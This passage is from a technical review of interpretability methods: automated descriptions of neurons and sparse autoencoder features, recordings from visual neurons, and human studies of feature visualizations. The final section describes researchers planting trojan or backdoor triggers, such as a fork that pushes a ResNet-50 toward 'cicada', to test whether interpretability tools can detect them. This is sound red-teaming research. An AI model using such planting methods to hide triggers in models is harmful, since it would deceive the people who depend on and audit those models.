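OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, but fewer than 1 percent scored 0.8 or higher. It acknowledged that some neurons may represent too many concepts for a short description. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in one layer scored 0.147 on average, while directions that the researchers had adjusted to be easy to describe averaged 0.718. GPT-4 could therefore describe a unit well when a short description fitted it.

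This procedure can hide a response mode at every stage. The 20 texts come from the top of the ranking, where a slightly weaker mode seldom appears. GPT-4 then has to summarize them in one short description, so it may leave out a minority of the examples or use a vague phrase that covers them all. Bills and colleagues noticed that the descriptions tended to be too broad.

The texts used to score a description can also miss the same mode. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that a score comes from only ten texts, five top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000", but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is about 0.5 percent, so the wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.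 The random texts are likewise unlikely to include an example of a rare mode that the description omits.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They used GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing words that matched each description, and collected sentences that activated the neuron. Of the matching words, 64 percent activated the neuron, and 50 percent of the words that activated it matched the description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but responded to "Philadelphia" in another. The researchers counted any activation above zero, so some of the activating words that did not match the description could reflect weak responses rather than separate modes.

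Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher original scores were no more accurate in the new test (correlation −0.1). Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between prompts and found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts in the model's computation.

### Five descriptions for each unit

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, allow a unit to have several descriptions. Their method, PRISM, has five steps:

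1. Run a large collection of web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the unit's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced ranks within the top 1 percent.
3. Convert each excerpt into a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that gives similar texts similar vectors, and divide the vectors into five clusters with k-means.
4. Give the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
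5. Convert the five descriptions into vectors and average the cosine similarity of all ten pairs.

The last step produces the polysemanticity score. A lower score, despite its name, means the unit is more polysemantic, because its descriptions differ more. OpenAI's data had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM produced descriptions of it as different as quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

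Sampling from the top 1 percent helps reveal slightly weaker modes but not rare ones. A mode that accounts for 1 percent of these excerpts would supply about ten of the 1,000, probably too few to form one of five clusters. The clusters may also reflect the topics of the excerpts instead of what activates the unit. A neuron that responds only to the word "Thursday" could get separate clusters for sport, school and church, because the sentence encoder represents the whole excerpt.

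To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that matched it, then compared how strongly the unit activated on these and on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score (the area under the ROC curve, or AUC) is the proportion of pairs, each with one matching and one unrelated text, in which the matching text activates the unit more. Guessing would give 0.5. They tested about 60 units in each of four models. For GPT-2 XL, they compared PRISM's descriptions with OpenAI's, and for the other three models, with those from another method, Output-Centric.

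| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | Earlier method, one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing PRISM's best-of-five scores with the score of a single description favors PRISM, because it gets five attempts. As a control, Kopf and colleagues randomly reassigned PRISM's GPT-2 XL descriptions to other neurons. The best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's one description of the correct neuron. PRISM scored well above this, at 0.85, when its descriptions were matched to the correct neurons, so at least one of them usually captures something the neuron responds to.

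The mean score is a better measure of whether PRISM finds several modes. If a neuron had five modes and PRISM described them all, all five descriptions should score well. On GPT-2 XL, the average PRISM description was only about as good as OpenAI's single one, and on Llama it was barely better than guessing. The Llama descriptions also differed from each other almost as much as descriptions of unrelated neurons do. Kopf and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond to more diverse concepts, but inaccurate descriptions would look diverse too.

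PRISM had no clear advantage on sparse autoencoder features. The test may suit these features poorly, because many are inactive on most tokens and the score averages over the whole text. The formula, as Kopf and colleagues write it, also counts a pair of texts with equal activations as a failure, which might help explain a mean below 0.5.

The researchers repeated the procedure on GPT-2 XL at lower levels of activation. The best of five descriptions scored 0.85 for the top quarter of excerpts, the same as for the top 1 percent, but only 0.69 for the bottom quarter. Descriptions of random sentences scored about the same, at 0.68. The method therefore found meaningful patterns well below the strongest activations, but not among the weakest.

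In the only check against human judgement, one co-author described the clusters for six units without seeing Gemini's descriptions. The co-author's ratings of polysemanticity broadly agreed with PRISM's scores, but the descriptions did not always match Gemini's. For one neuron, the co-author listed "separation" and "encryption", whereas Gemini listed "recollection" and "personal experiences".

### Revising descriptions with activations

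*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also produces several descriptions of a neuron, but tests and revises each one. GPT-4o first writes loose descriptions of the texts that activate the neuron most, including every plausible trigger. It then splits these descriptions into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. For each group, GPT-4o suggests eight revisions of a representative description per round, for up to five rounds, using the scores of earlier versions. The method keeps the version with the highest score, which is the correlation between the neuron's true activations and those that another language model predicts from the description.

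Liu and colleagues examined 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in one Llama layer.

These gains are relative to the same method without revision, and the comparison with an earlier single-description method consists only of examples. If the final scores come from the same texts used to choose the best of up to 40 revisions, that choice would itself raise the scores somewhat.

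The number of meanings is harder to interpret, because the method groups GPT-4o's statements rather than the texts. One Llama neuron has three descriptions: the word "Rolla", names of towns known for particular institutions, and town names in general. Since Rolla is a university town in Missouri, these look like one concept at three levels of generality. For another neuron, GPT-4o initially listed words such as "calculate" and "compute", but all six final descriptions are about details of computer code, such as comments and unfinished snippets. The method can therefore count one concept several times and omit a possible meaning.

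### Whether sparse autoencoders remove the problem

SAEs are meant to produce features that each have one meaning, so a successful SAE would make multiple descriptions largely unnecessary. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe SAEs as extracting monosemantic features. Some early support came from a study in which one author rated 162 neurons and dictionary features of a language model, using examples from the full range of activations. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) report that the dictionary features were much easier to interpret. Their own experiments with 481 people also favoured dictionaries over neurons, but the dictionaries were for image networks and came from a method other than an SAE.

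#### How much SAEs reduce sharing

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how often different concepts share the same units. They used text with known labels, such as four parts of speech, and found the 80 units with the highest average activation for each label. In Gemma 2 2B, all four parts of speech shared about 38 percent of these units. The figure fell to about 18 percent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 16,000 features, and was lower again in an SAE with about 65,000.

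They also scored how much a unit's activations differ across labels, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For parts of speech, the average score rose from 0.34 for the model's own units to 0.54 for the smaller SAE and 0.60 for the larger one. Part of this rise may come from sparsity alone, because any unit that is active for only one label scores 1, and a feature that is rarely active will often be active for only one label by chance.

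A high score also does not mean that a unit has only one response mode. The cat-and-car neuron could score well if cats and cars activated it at clearly different levels, but the same difference would keep cars off a short list of top examples. The labels are also broad, so a feature that responded to both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" would count as responding only to nouns.

Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to remove one concept from a model while preserving the others. When they weakened each activation according to how typical its level was of the target concept, SAE features worked better than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched off the relevant units completely, SAE features worked better in only 19. This suggests that many of the leading features still carried information about other concepts, which was lost when they were switched off completely.

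#### The features that matter most

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that evaluations should not focus on the average feature, because a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activation. The ten most frequently active features typically supply about 8 percent of the total activation on an input, even in SAEs with thousands of features.

They also warn that testing a description on random texts can hide a feature's second meaning, as with neurons. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only about one token in 10,000, a small random sample will probably contain neither, and a description that mentions only Socrates will seem perfect.

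Zhang and Wang's alternative is to take one text from each of the low, middle and high parts of a feature's activation range. A language model is given the feature's description and ranks the three texts by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. In a trial with 80 artificial features, they compared correct descriptions with versions that swapped the middle and high levels. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, but for at most 22 on tests that check only whether a feature is active.

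Zhang and Wang sampled more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. For the quarter of features that contribute most activation, the ranking was correct 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it. The descriptions failed on more than a third of the questions in both groups, but vague descriptions could cause these failures even if each feature had only one meaning.

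To address this uncertainty, the researchers used 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and did not need a language model as judge. The features that contributed most were again less likely to stay within a single concept, which supports their claim that the most active features are more polysemantic, at least for artificial data.

Even the ranking test could miss a rare second mode. If Los Angeles accounted for only 2 percent of a feature's strong activations, about one of 50 questions would have a Los Angeles text in the high position, and a wrong answer to that question would hardly change the score.

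#### Features that miss their own concept

A description can also be wrong because it is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features. The site described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to match this description did not activate it. The feature responded to material about the programming language Dart. Another feature, described as responding to third-person singular verbs, responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles.

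Even when the texts that activate a feature clearly illustrate one concept, the feature may not respond to other examples of that concept. Tian, Tian and Hu tested this without relying on written descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it and asked the model to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the proportion of the new texts that activate it.

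Most features had high sensitivity. Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. In one of the larger SAEs, Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the similar texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. A feature that seems to detect harmful requests could therefore miss many of them.

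Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the new texts that had activated it. The results apply only to fairly common features that work on short passages, because the researchers excluded the rest, including 79 percent of the features in the million-feature SAEs.

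One known cause of missed examples is feature absorption. An SAE may learn a general feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. Because training favors using few features at once, the algebra feature can activate alone on algebra, leaving the mathematics feature inactive. Someone looking at the mathematics feature's examples would see no sign of this gap. Fereidouni and colleagues found that larger SAEs can separate concepts better, but absorption can also make their individual features less reliable detectors.

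Tian and colleagues' test generates new texts from examples that the observer already has, so it does not search for hidden modes. A feature could have perfect sensitivity for everything in its 15 examples and also respond to something quite different.

#### Why some mixing may remain

The SAE training objective may cause part of the difficulty. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied simplified SAEs mathematically and in experiments. They found that forcing every feature to have one meaning makes the reconstruction less accurate and requires more active features. An SAE that does well on this objective may therefore still have features that combine several concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites a related finding that SAEs fully recover the true features only when those features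 are extremely sparse.

In Mencattini and colleagues' analysis, how much the best possible SAE mixes concepts depends on its training data, especially on how often concepts occur together. An SAE trained on novels might therefore mix different concepts than one trained on Wikipedia, even if both analyse the same language model.

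## Recordings from the visual brain

Neuroscientists also find that what a neuron seems to detect depends on which inputs they test, and they can test far fewer than researchers who study artificial networks. A patient may have half an hour to look at pictures, and a monkey can see perhaps 15,000 in a session. Traditionally, neuroscientists have looked for the stimulus that makes a neuron fire most. More recently, they have fitted artificial networks to recorded neurons and run activation maximization on those networks.

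### Neurons that respond to one person

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find where their seizures began. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight versions of each picture that had made a neuron fire.

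One neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures in the session, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. The Halle Berry neuron responded to photographs of her, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of someone else as Catwoman. A photograph and a printed name share no shape or colour that could explain the response, whereas a V shape might explain the responses of the cat-and-car neuron. The facets seem to belong together only because they refer to the same person, as with the CLIP neuron for Spider-Man.

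Another recorded unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and to the words "Sydney Opera". The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so for this patient they were facets of one concept. An observer who didn't know this could easily have called the unit polysemantic.

Of 993 recordings, 132 showed a response to at least one picture, and 51 of those showed consistent responses to different pictures of the same person or thing. Eight of the 51 showed responses to two people, or to a person and an object. In six of these eight, the electrode had picked up several neurons that the researchers could not separate, so the two responses may have come from different cells. Only two of the 30 recordings from clearly single neurons showed responses to two subjects.

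The true number is probably higher. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that they tested only a tiny part of what a neuron could respond to, and that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests each neuron may respond to more than one subject. Suppose a patient can recognize 10,000 people and things. If a neuron responded to only one of them, 94 randomly chosen pictures would have less than a 1 percent chance of including that subject. If it responded to 20, the chance of including at least one would be about 17 percent. The argument is weaker if more neurons respond to familiar people, because the researchers used many pictures of celebrities and chose some pictures after interviewing the patient.

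A neuron's second response can also be weaker than its first. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later report of a neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

### One feature that excites and another that suppresses

The Aniston neuron was almost silent before a picture appeared, so its activity could hardly fall. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such selective neurons with those in visual cortex, where responses typically change by degrees. Many neurons in visual cortex also fire steadily when there is nothing to see, and a picture can lower their activity as well as raise it.

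In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied both effects in macaque monkeys. They used recordings of 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, an intermediate area that responds to more complex shapes, textures and colours. The recordings for each area came from two monkeys. In each session, a monkey saw 7,500 to 15,000 different images for 120 milliseconds each.

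The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network that predicts its response to any image. The first part of the network came from an existing image classifier. The last part learned, for each neuron, which position in the image mattered and how to weight the classifier's features there. The researchers compared each twin's predictions for new images with the neuron's average recorded responses, and kept only neurons with a correlation above 0.4. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98 percent) and 205 in V4 (52 percent). The threshold is fairly low, since predictions with a correlation of 0.4 account for only 16 percent of the variance in a neuron's average responses.

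The twins predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs. For each neuron, the researchers measured the skewness of these responses, which is high if a few images produce much stronger responses than the rest and near zero if the responses spread evenly to both sides of the average. They focused on the 315 V1 neurons and 168 V4 neurons with a skewness below 2. Neurons with low skewness tended to have a higher baseline, meaning they fired more while the monkey looked at a grey screen. Skewness varied continuously from neuron to neuron, so the cutoff is a convenience.

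For each of these neurons, the researchers synthesized images from random noise, some to maximize the twin's response and others to minimize it. They also picked the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They gave all the images the same overall contrast, so a low response could not be due to a faint image.

The images that most excited V1 neurons contained edges and stripes at particular angles, as decades of earlier work would predict. The images that most suppressed these neurons also had a clear structure. They could differ from the exciting images in spacing, position or texture, as well as by having stripes at right angles. In V4, a neuron might respond strongly to one arrangement of curves or colours and be suppressed by another.

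To check this impression, Karantzas and colleagues used a model of how similar images look to people. The ten most suppressing images resembled each other more than they resembled random images for 281 of the 315 V1 neurons and all 168 V4 neurons. The same was true of the most exciting images for 293 V1 neurons and all 168 V4 neurons.

### Checks on real neurons and in mice

Most of this evidence comes from the twins, and the researchers did not show the synthesized images to the monkeys. However, they had recorded responses to the test images, which they had not used to fit the twins. For neurons with low skewness, the test image with the lowest predicted response generally reduced firing below the baseline. For the other neurons, the prediction was little better than chance, since most images left their activity near a low baseline.

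In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) tested suppression more directly. They fitted models to V4 neurons and used them to choose, from 500,000 natural images, the ten that the models predicted would excite each neuron most and the ten that would suppress it most. They showed these images to the monkey in a later session. The typical response to the exciting images was at about the 98th percentile of the neuron's responses to random images, and the typical response to the suppressing images was between the 5th and 6th. The neurons also fired less during the suppressing images than during a blank grey screen, so the images suppressed the neurons rather than merely failing to excite them.

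Karantzas and colleagues repeated their analysis with 1,074 neurons from three visual areas in eight mice. About 92 percent passed the same accuracy threshold. In all three areas, many neurons had low skewness, and these again tended to have higher baselines. They used the twins to screen 200,000 images for each neuron, and the highest- and lowest-ranked images showed different, consistent patterns. Suppression by particular features therefore seems to occur in both species, although the features themselves differ.

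### What a search for the maximum would have missed

A search for the maximum alone would have found the exciting feature, but not that the neuron fires steadily without it or that another feature reduces this firing. Suppose two V4 neurons respond most to the same curved outline, but one is suppressed by branching patterns and the other by a patch of red. Activation maximization would produce the same picture for both. Such pairs may be common, because Gondur and colleagues found that V4 neurons with similar exciting features were hardly more likely than chance to have similar suppressing ones.

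The suppressing feature helps predict how a neuron responds to ordinary images. For each V4 neuron, Karantzas and colleagues measured the similarity of about 200,000 images to the neuron's most exciting image and to its most suppressing one. In neurons with low skewness, these two similarities explained 23 percent of the variance in the twin's responses on average, compared with 4 percent when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing only the suppressing image also made the predictions worse. Even with both extremes, most of the variance remained unexplained, which fits the theoretical result of Geirhos and colleagues that extremes alone give little information about the responses between them.

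Gondur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training new networks to imitate their V4 models. Training on only the most exciting images, or only the most suppressing ones, worked worse than training on random images, but training on both worked better when the training set had fewer than about 5,000 images.

### Several exciting images for one neuron

A search for the maximum can also hide variety among the images that excite a neuron. The classic example is the complex cell in V1, which responds to stripes of a particular angle and width wherever the light and dark bands fall. A simple cell responds only when the bands are in the right places. The standard model of a complex cell uses two filters whose preferred patterns are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs and adds them. If the stripes are shifted by an angle φ, the two outputs are cos φ and sin φ, so the response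 is

cos²φ + sin²φ = 1

for every shift.

Real cells only approximate this. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* considers a cell whose response stays above 80 percent of its maximum for every shift but is highest for one. Activation maximization finds that peak and produces a single striped patch, just as it would for a simple cell. In a simulation, four of six random starts ended at that peak. When differences between the images were also rewarded, the six images spread evenly across the possible shifts. In the same study, the method distinguished simple from complex cells in a network fitted to macaque V1 recordings but found no other type of variation.

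In mice, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, did find another type. They recorded V1 neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, fitted a network overnight and synthesized the most exciting image for each neuron. Starting from 20 noisy copies of that image, they then changed the copies to minimize

L = (1/20) Σ over i of max(0.85 − r_i / r_best, 0) − λ · min over i ≠ j of d(I_i, I_j),

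where r_i is the predicted response to image I_i, r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term is zero once every image reaches 85 percent of the best response. The second rewards the distance between the two most similar images, so adding near-duplicates does not help. The researchers used the largest λ that kept all 20 images above the limit.

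The next day, the researchers showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the single best image, less than the predicted 85 percent. For comparison, the researchers made images closer to the best image in pixel values but with random differences from it. These produced 55 percent as much response as the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerated the changes in the varied images much better than random changes.

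For many neurons, the 20 images had the same pattern in one part of the neuron's field of view and different pieces of a single texture in the other. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They confirmed it by combining the fixed pattern with random pieces of the texture, which produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images. Filling the whole area with texture produced only 31 percent. The single best image contains just one piece of the texture, so it doesn't show that other pieces would work nearly as well.

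A small probe dataset would seldom have revealed this. Only 0.006 percent of 41 million photograph patches reached 85 percent of the best response in the model. At that rate, 5,100 patches would include an average of 0.3 such patches per neuron.

### What carries over to artificial networks

A suppressing feature differs from a second response mode like that of the cat-and-car neuron, because it lowers the activation, while cats and cars both raise it. Minimizing that neuron's activation would therefore not reveal the cars. The macaque results also do not show that each neuron has only one exciting mode, since a list of ten photographs can leave out a slightly weaker mode.

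Reversing the gradient steps is an easy way to search for an artificial unit's lowest activation. This search is not useful after a ReLU, because many unrelated inputs share the lowest activation, zero. Gondur and colleagues measured a median skewness of 0.87 for V4 neurons, compared with 2.06 for units after the ReLU in a middle layer of ResNet50 and 4.43 in a late layer. Suppression is easier to study in the sum before the ReLU, or in output class units, which have no ReLU.

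The method for finding varied exciting images transfers more directly, but it mainly searches near the best image. The 85 percent limit excludes weaker modes, and even a second mode above the limit could be hard to reach if the images between it and the first produced weak responses. Ding and colleagues repeated the synthesis from random noise for 97 neurons and got similar images, which makes a second mode with a large basin less likely.

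Images synthesized for a brain also depend on how well the twin fits. If the recordings included no pictures of cars, a twin might never learn that a neuron responds to them, and screening a million photographs with it would not reveal that response. A twin can also be wrong about the images it generates. Gondur and colleagues found that synthesized exciting images worked about as well as natural ones on real V4 neurons, but synthesized suppressing images reduced firing less than natural ones did. Neither problem arises with an artificial unit, because researchers can compute its gradient directly and measure its exact activation on any image.

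## Tests with people and with planted triggers

Researchers can measure an artificial unit's activation on any image, but this does not tell them whether a visualization or a list of examples helps a person understand the unit. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement it makes to people's predictions of a model's behaviour:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

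They define debugging utility in the same way, as the increase in the chance that people fix an error. Several studies have tested prediction by asking people which images activate a unit. Others are closer to debugging, because researchers plant a fault in a network and see whether anyone can identify it.

### Choosing the image that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little. The participants then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, they thought would activate the channel more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

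Ten participants were right 82 percent of the time when their reference images were synthesized by the method from *Feature Visualization*, 92 percent of the time when they were photographs, and only slightly more often than chance without any references. The synthesized images therefore improved accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, and photographs improved it by about 40. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a baseline. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

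A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 percent for a photograph and 64 percent for a synthesized image. With nine images from each extreme, it rose to 91 percent for photographs but only to 72 percent for synthesized images. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Channels that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

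These results are for one visualization method, and newer ones may do better. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to compare methods, for example by judging how well a picture of a hidden unit matched photographs that strongly activate it. Their own method, VITAL, did best both in this comparison and in a test modelled on the one by Borowski and colleagues.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

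This task arguably does not test the main advantage that Olah and colleagues see in synthesized images, which is that they show what causes a response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. The 323 online participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

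Participants with synthesized references were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those without references. Participants given photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch were right between 66 and 67 percent of the time. The synthesized images therefore had no clear advantage over the other references in showing causes.

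The improvement was also small compared with what simple rules achieve. Always choosing the copy where the square hides less of the main object scores 63 percent, and so does always choosing the copy where it covers the plainer area. Carelessness probably does not explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants.

*Sparks of Explainability* describes a later study in which 174 participants did the same task. Both the visualization method and the network significantly affected their accuracy. Some visualizations seem to help more than others, so the 2021 result may not apply to every method.

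### Larger networks and an automated test

If networks had more units and more training data, each unit might specialize in one thing and become easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using the original task of choosing between two photographs. They tested 767 units from nine networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

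With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, though slightly less often for the newest networks than for InceptionV1, the oldest. Synthesized images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. A network's size and training data therefore seem to have little effect on how well people do at this task.

Testing every unit of even one network with people would be expensive. The researchers estimated a cost of about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the test images with high and low activation, let E⁺ and E⁻ be the corresponding sets of reference images, and let s be the average similarity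 of a test image to a set. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

p = σ( α [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] ),

where σ converts any number into a probability and α adjusts the results to the range of human scores. If both test images resemble the two sets equally, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images.

The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the randomness of the human answers allows. The researchers also used the method to predict which untested units of two networks would be easiest and hardest, and a new experiment with 236 people confirmed the predictions.

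Zimmermann and colleagues could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of −0.54. In a small initial comparison, sparse autoencoder features scored no better overall than the original units.

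Automated tests for language models have also become cheaper. According to Zhang and Wang, a system called Delphi scores descriptions of features at about 1/150 of the cost of OpenAI's original method.

### How a person can score well without knowing about a second mode

In nearly all of these tests, the test images come from the same extremes of activation as the reference images. Borowski and colleagues did this deliberately, to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. They also mention the criticism that maximally activating reference images can miss weaker features, and maximally activating test images can miss them too.

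In the 2023 study, the strongly activating reference and test images for each unit all came from its top 200 images in the ImageNet training set. In the earlier invented dataset of a million inputs, where 10,000 inputs of kind A and 10,000 of kind B have average activations of 10 and 8, the expected number of B inputs among the top 200 is only about 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about B could therefore answer every question correctly, even though B accounts for about a third of all activations above 8.

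The test can make a unit look easier to understand when one of its modes is hidden. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the difficult channels tended to have varied reference images. The automated score also falls when the references are mixed. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.6 to other cats and 0.2 to cars. If the references are all cats, the average similarity is 0.6, but if half are cars, it is 0.4. The cat-and-car neuron would therefore score lower if its top images included both cats and cars than if the cars were just below the cutoff.

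For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made the test harder by using test images with less extreme activations while keeping the same references. Even at the 99th percentile, people's accuracy fell greatly with photographs and almost to chance with synthesized images. Units that had been easy in the original test did not necessarily stay easy. The original scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people understand a unit's behaviour below its strongest responses.

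A hidden second mode would produce such a drop. In the invented dataset, the 99th percentile is an activation of 9, where A and B inputs are equally common. A person who recognized only A would answer correctly when the test image was an A and guess when it was a B, scoring 75 percent on average. But accuracy could also fall for a unit with only one mode, since photographs that activate it less may show the same feature less clearly. Researchers could help distinguish these cases by checking whether the photographs people got wrong resemble each other.

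Zimmermann and colleagues argue against the idea that the harder test images belong to a different mode. If those images did, the histogram of a unit's activations might have a separate peak for the strongest activations, but the histograms they found had one peak and tapered off smoothly. This is weak evidence, because different kinds of images can share a single peak. If the activations for cats and for cars each tapered off smoothly from the same low peak, the combined histogram would too. Even in the invented dataset, where the average activations of A and B differ by two standard deviations, the combined histogram has a single peak centred on 9.

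People can also choose correctly without understanding what activates the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which should carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. Participants could still see the weakly activating references, so they could rule out the test image that resembled them. Someone who had never seen a car among the references could choose a photograph of a car in the same way. A person could therefore pass a test that includes images from the unit's second mode without knowing about that mode.

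The size of this effect can change which network looks more interpretable. In the earlier study, people scored 83 percent on the ResNet-50 and 80 percent on the transformer. But the ResNet-50 score is only 23 points above its new baseline for uninformed guessing, while the transformer score is about 26 points above its own.

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that have no second image to rule out. In one, people see a new photograph and click where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The photographs for the clicking task appear to be chosen at random from those in which the feature was important for the network's decision. They need not be the ones that activate it most, so a second mode has a better chance of appearing. The score for a description still depends on how well it matches the nine images that activate the feature most,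 so leaving out a mode absent from those images would not lower the score.

The experiments tested 377 participants on sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a standard classifier and 71 for DINOv2. Yet participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, so confidence in an interpretation is a poor sign that it is right.

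The older design is still used, for example in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). People had to predict a feature's activation across different parts of ten images, five top-activating and five random. A second kind of input that activates the feature more weakly would rarely appear in either group.

### Planting a second mode in a class

When people do badly on a natural unit, it is hard to know what they missed, because nobody has a full list of the unit's modes. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to respond to a trigger they choose. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers, also called trojans or backdoors, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trigger made the network tend to give an unrelated label. For example, a fork in a photograph raised the score for "cicada",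 so the cicada unit had one mode for the insect and another for forks.

Four triggers were small patches added to an image, four were changes in the style of the whole image, and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as the fork. The patches and style changes caused the intended mistake in 82 to 100 percent of test images, but the natural objects did so in only 31 to 43 percent.

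The researchers tested nine methods that synthesize or assemble images to show what drives a class score. Four were versions of activation maximization, applied either to the output class unit or to internal neurons. Most of the others searched for a small patch that, when added to other images, makes the network give the target label. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective.

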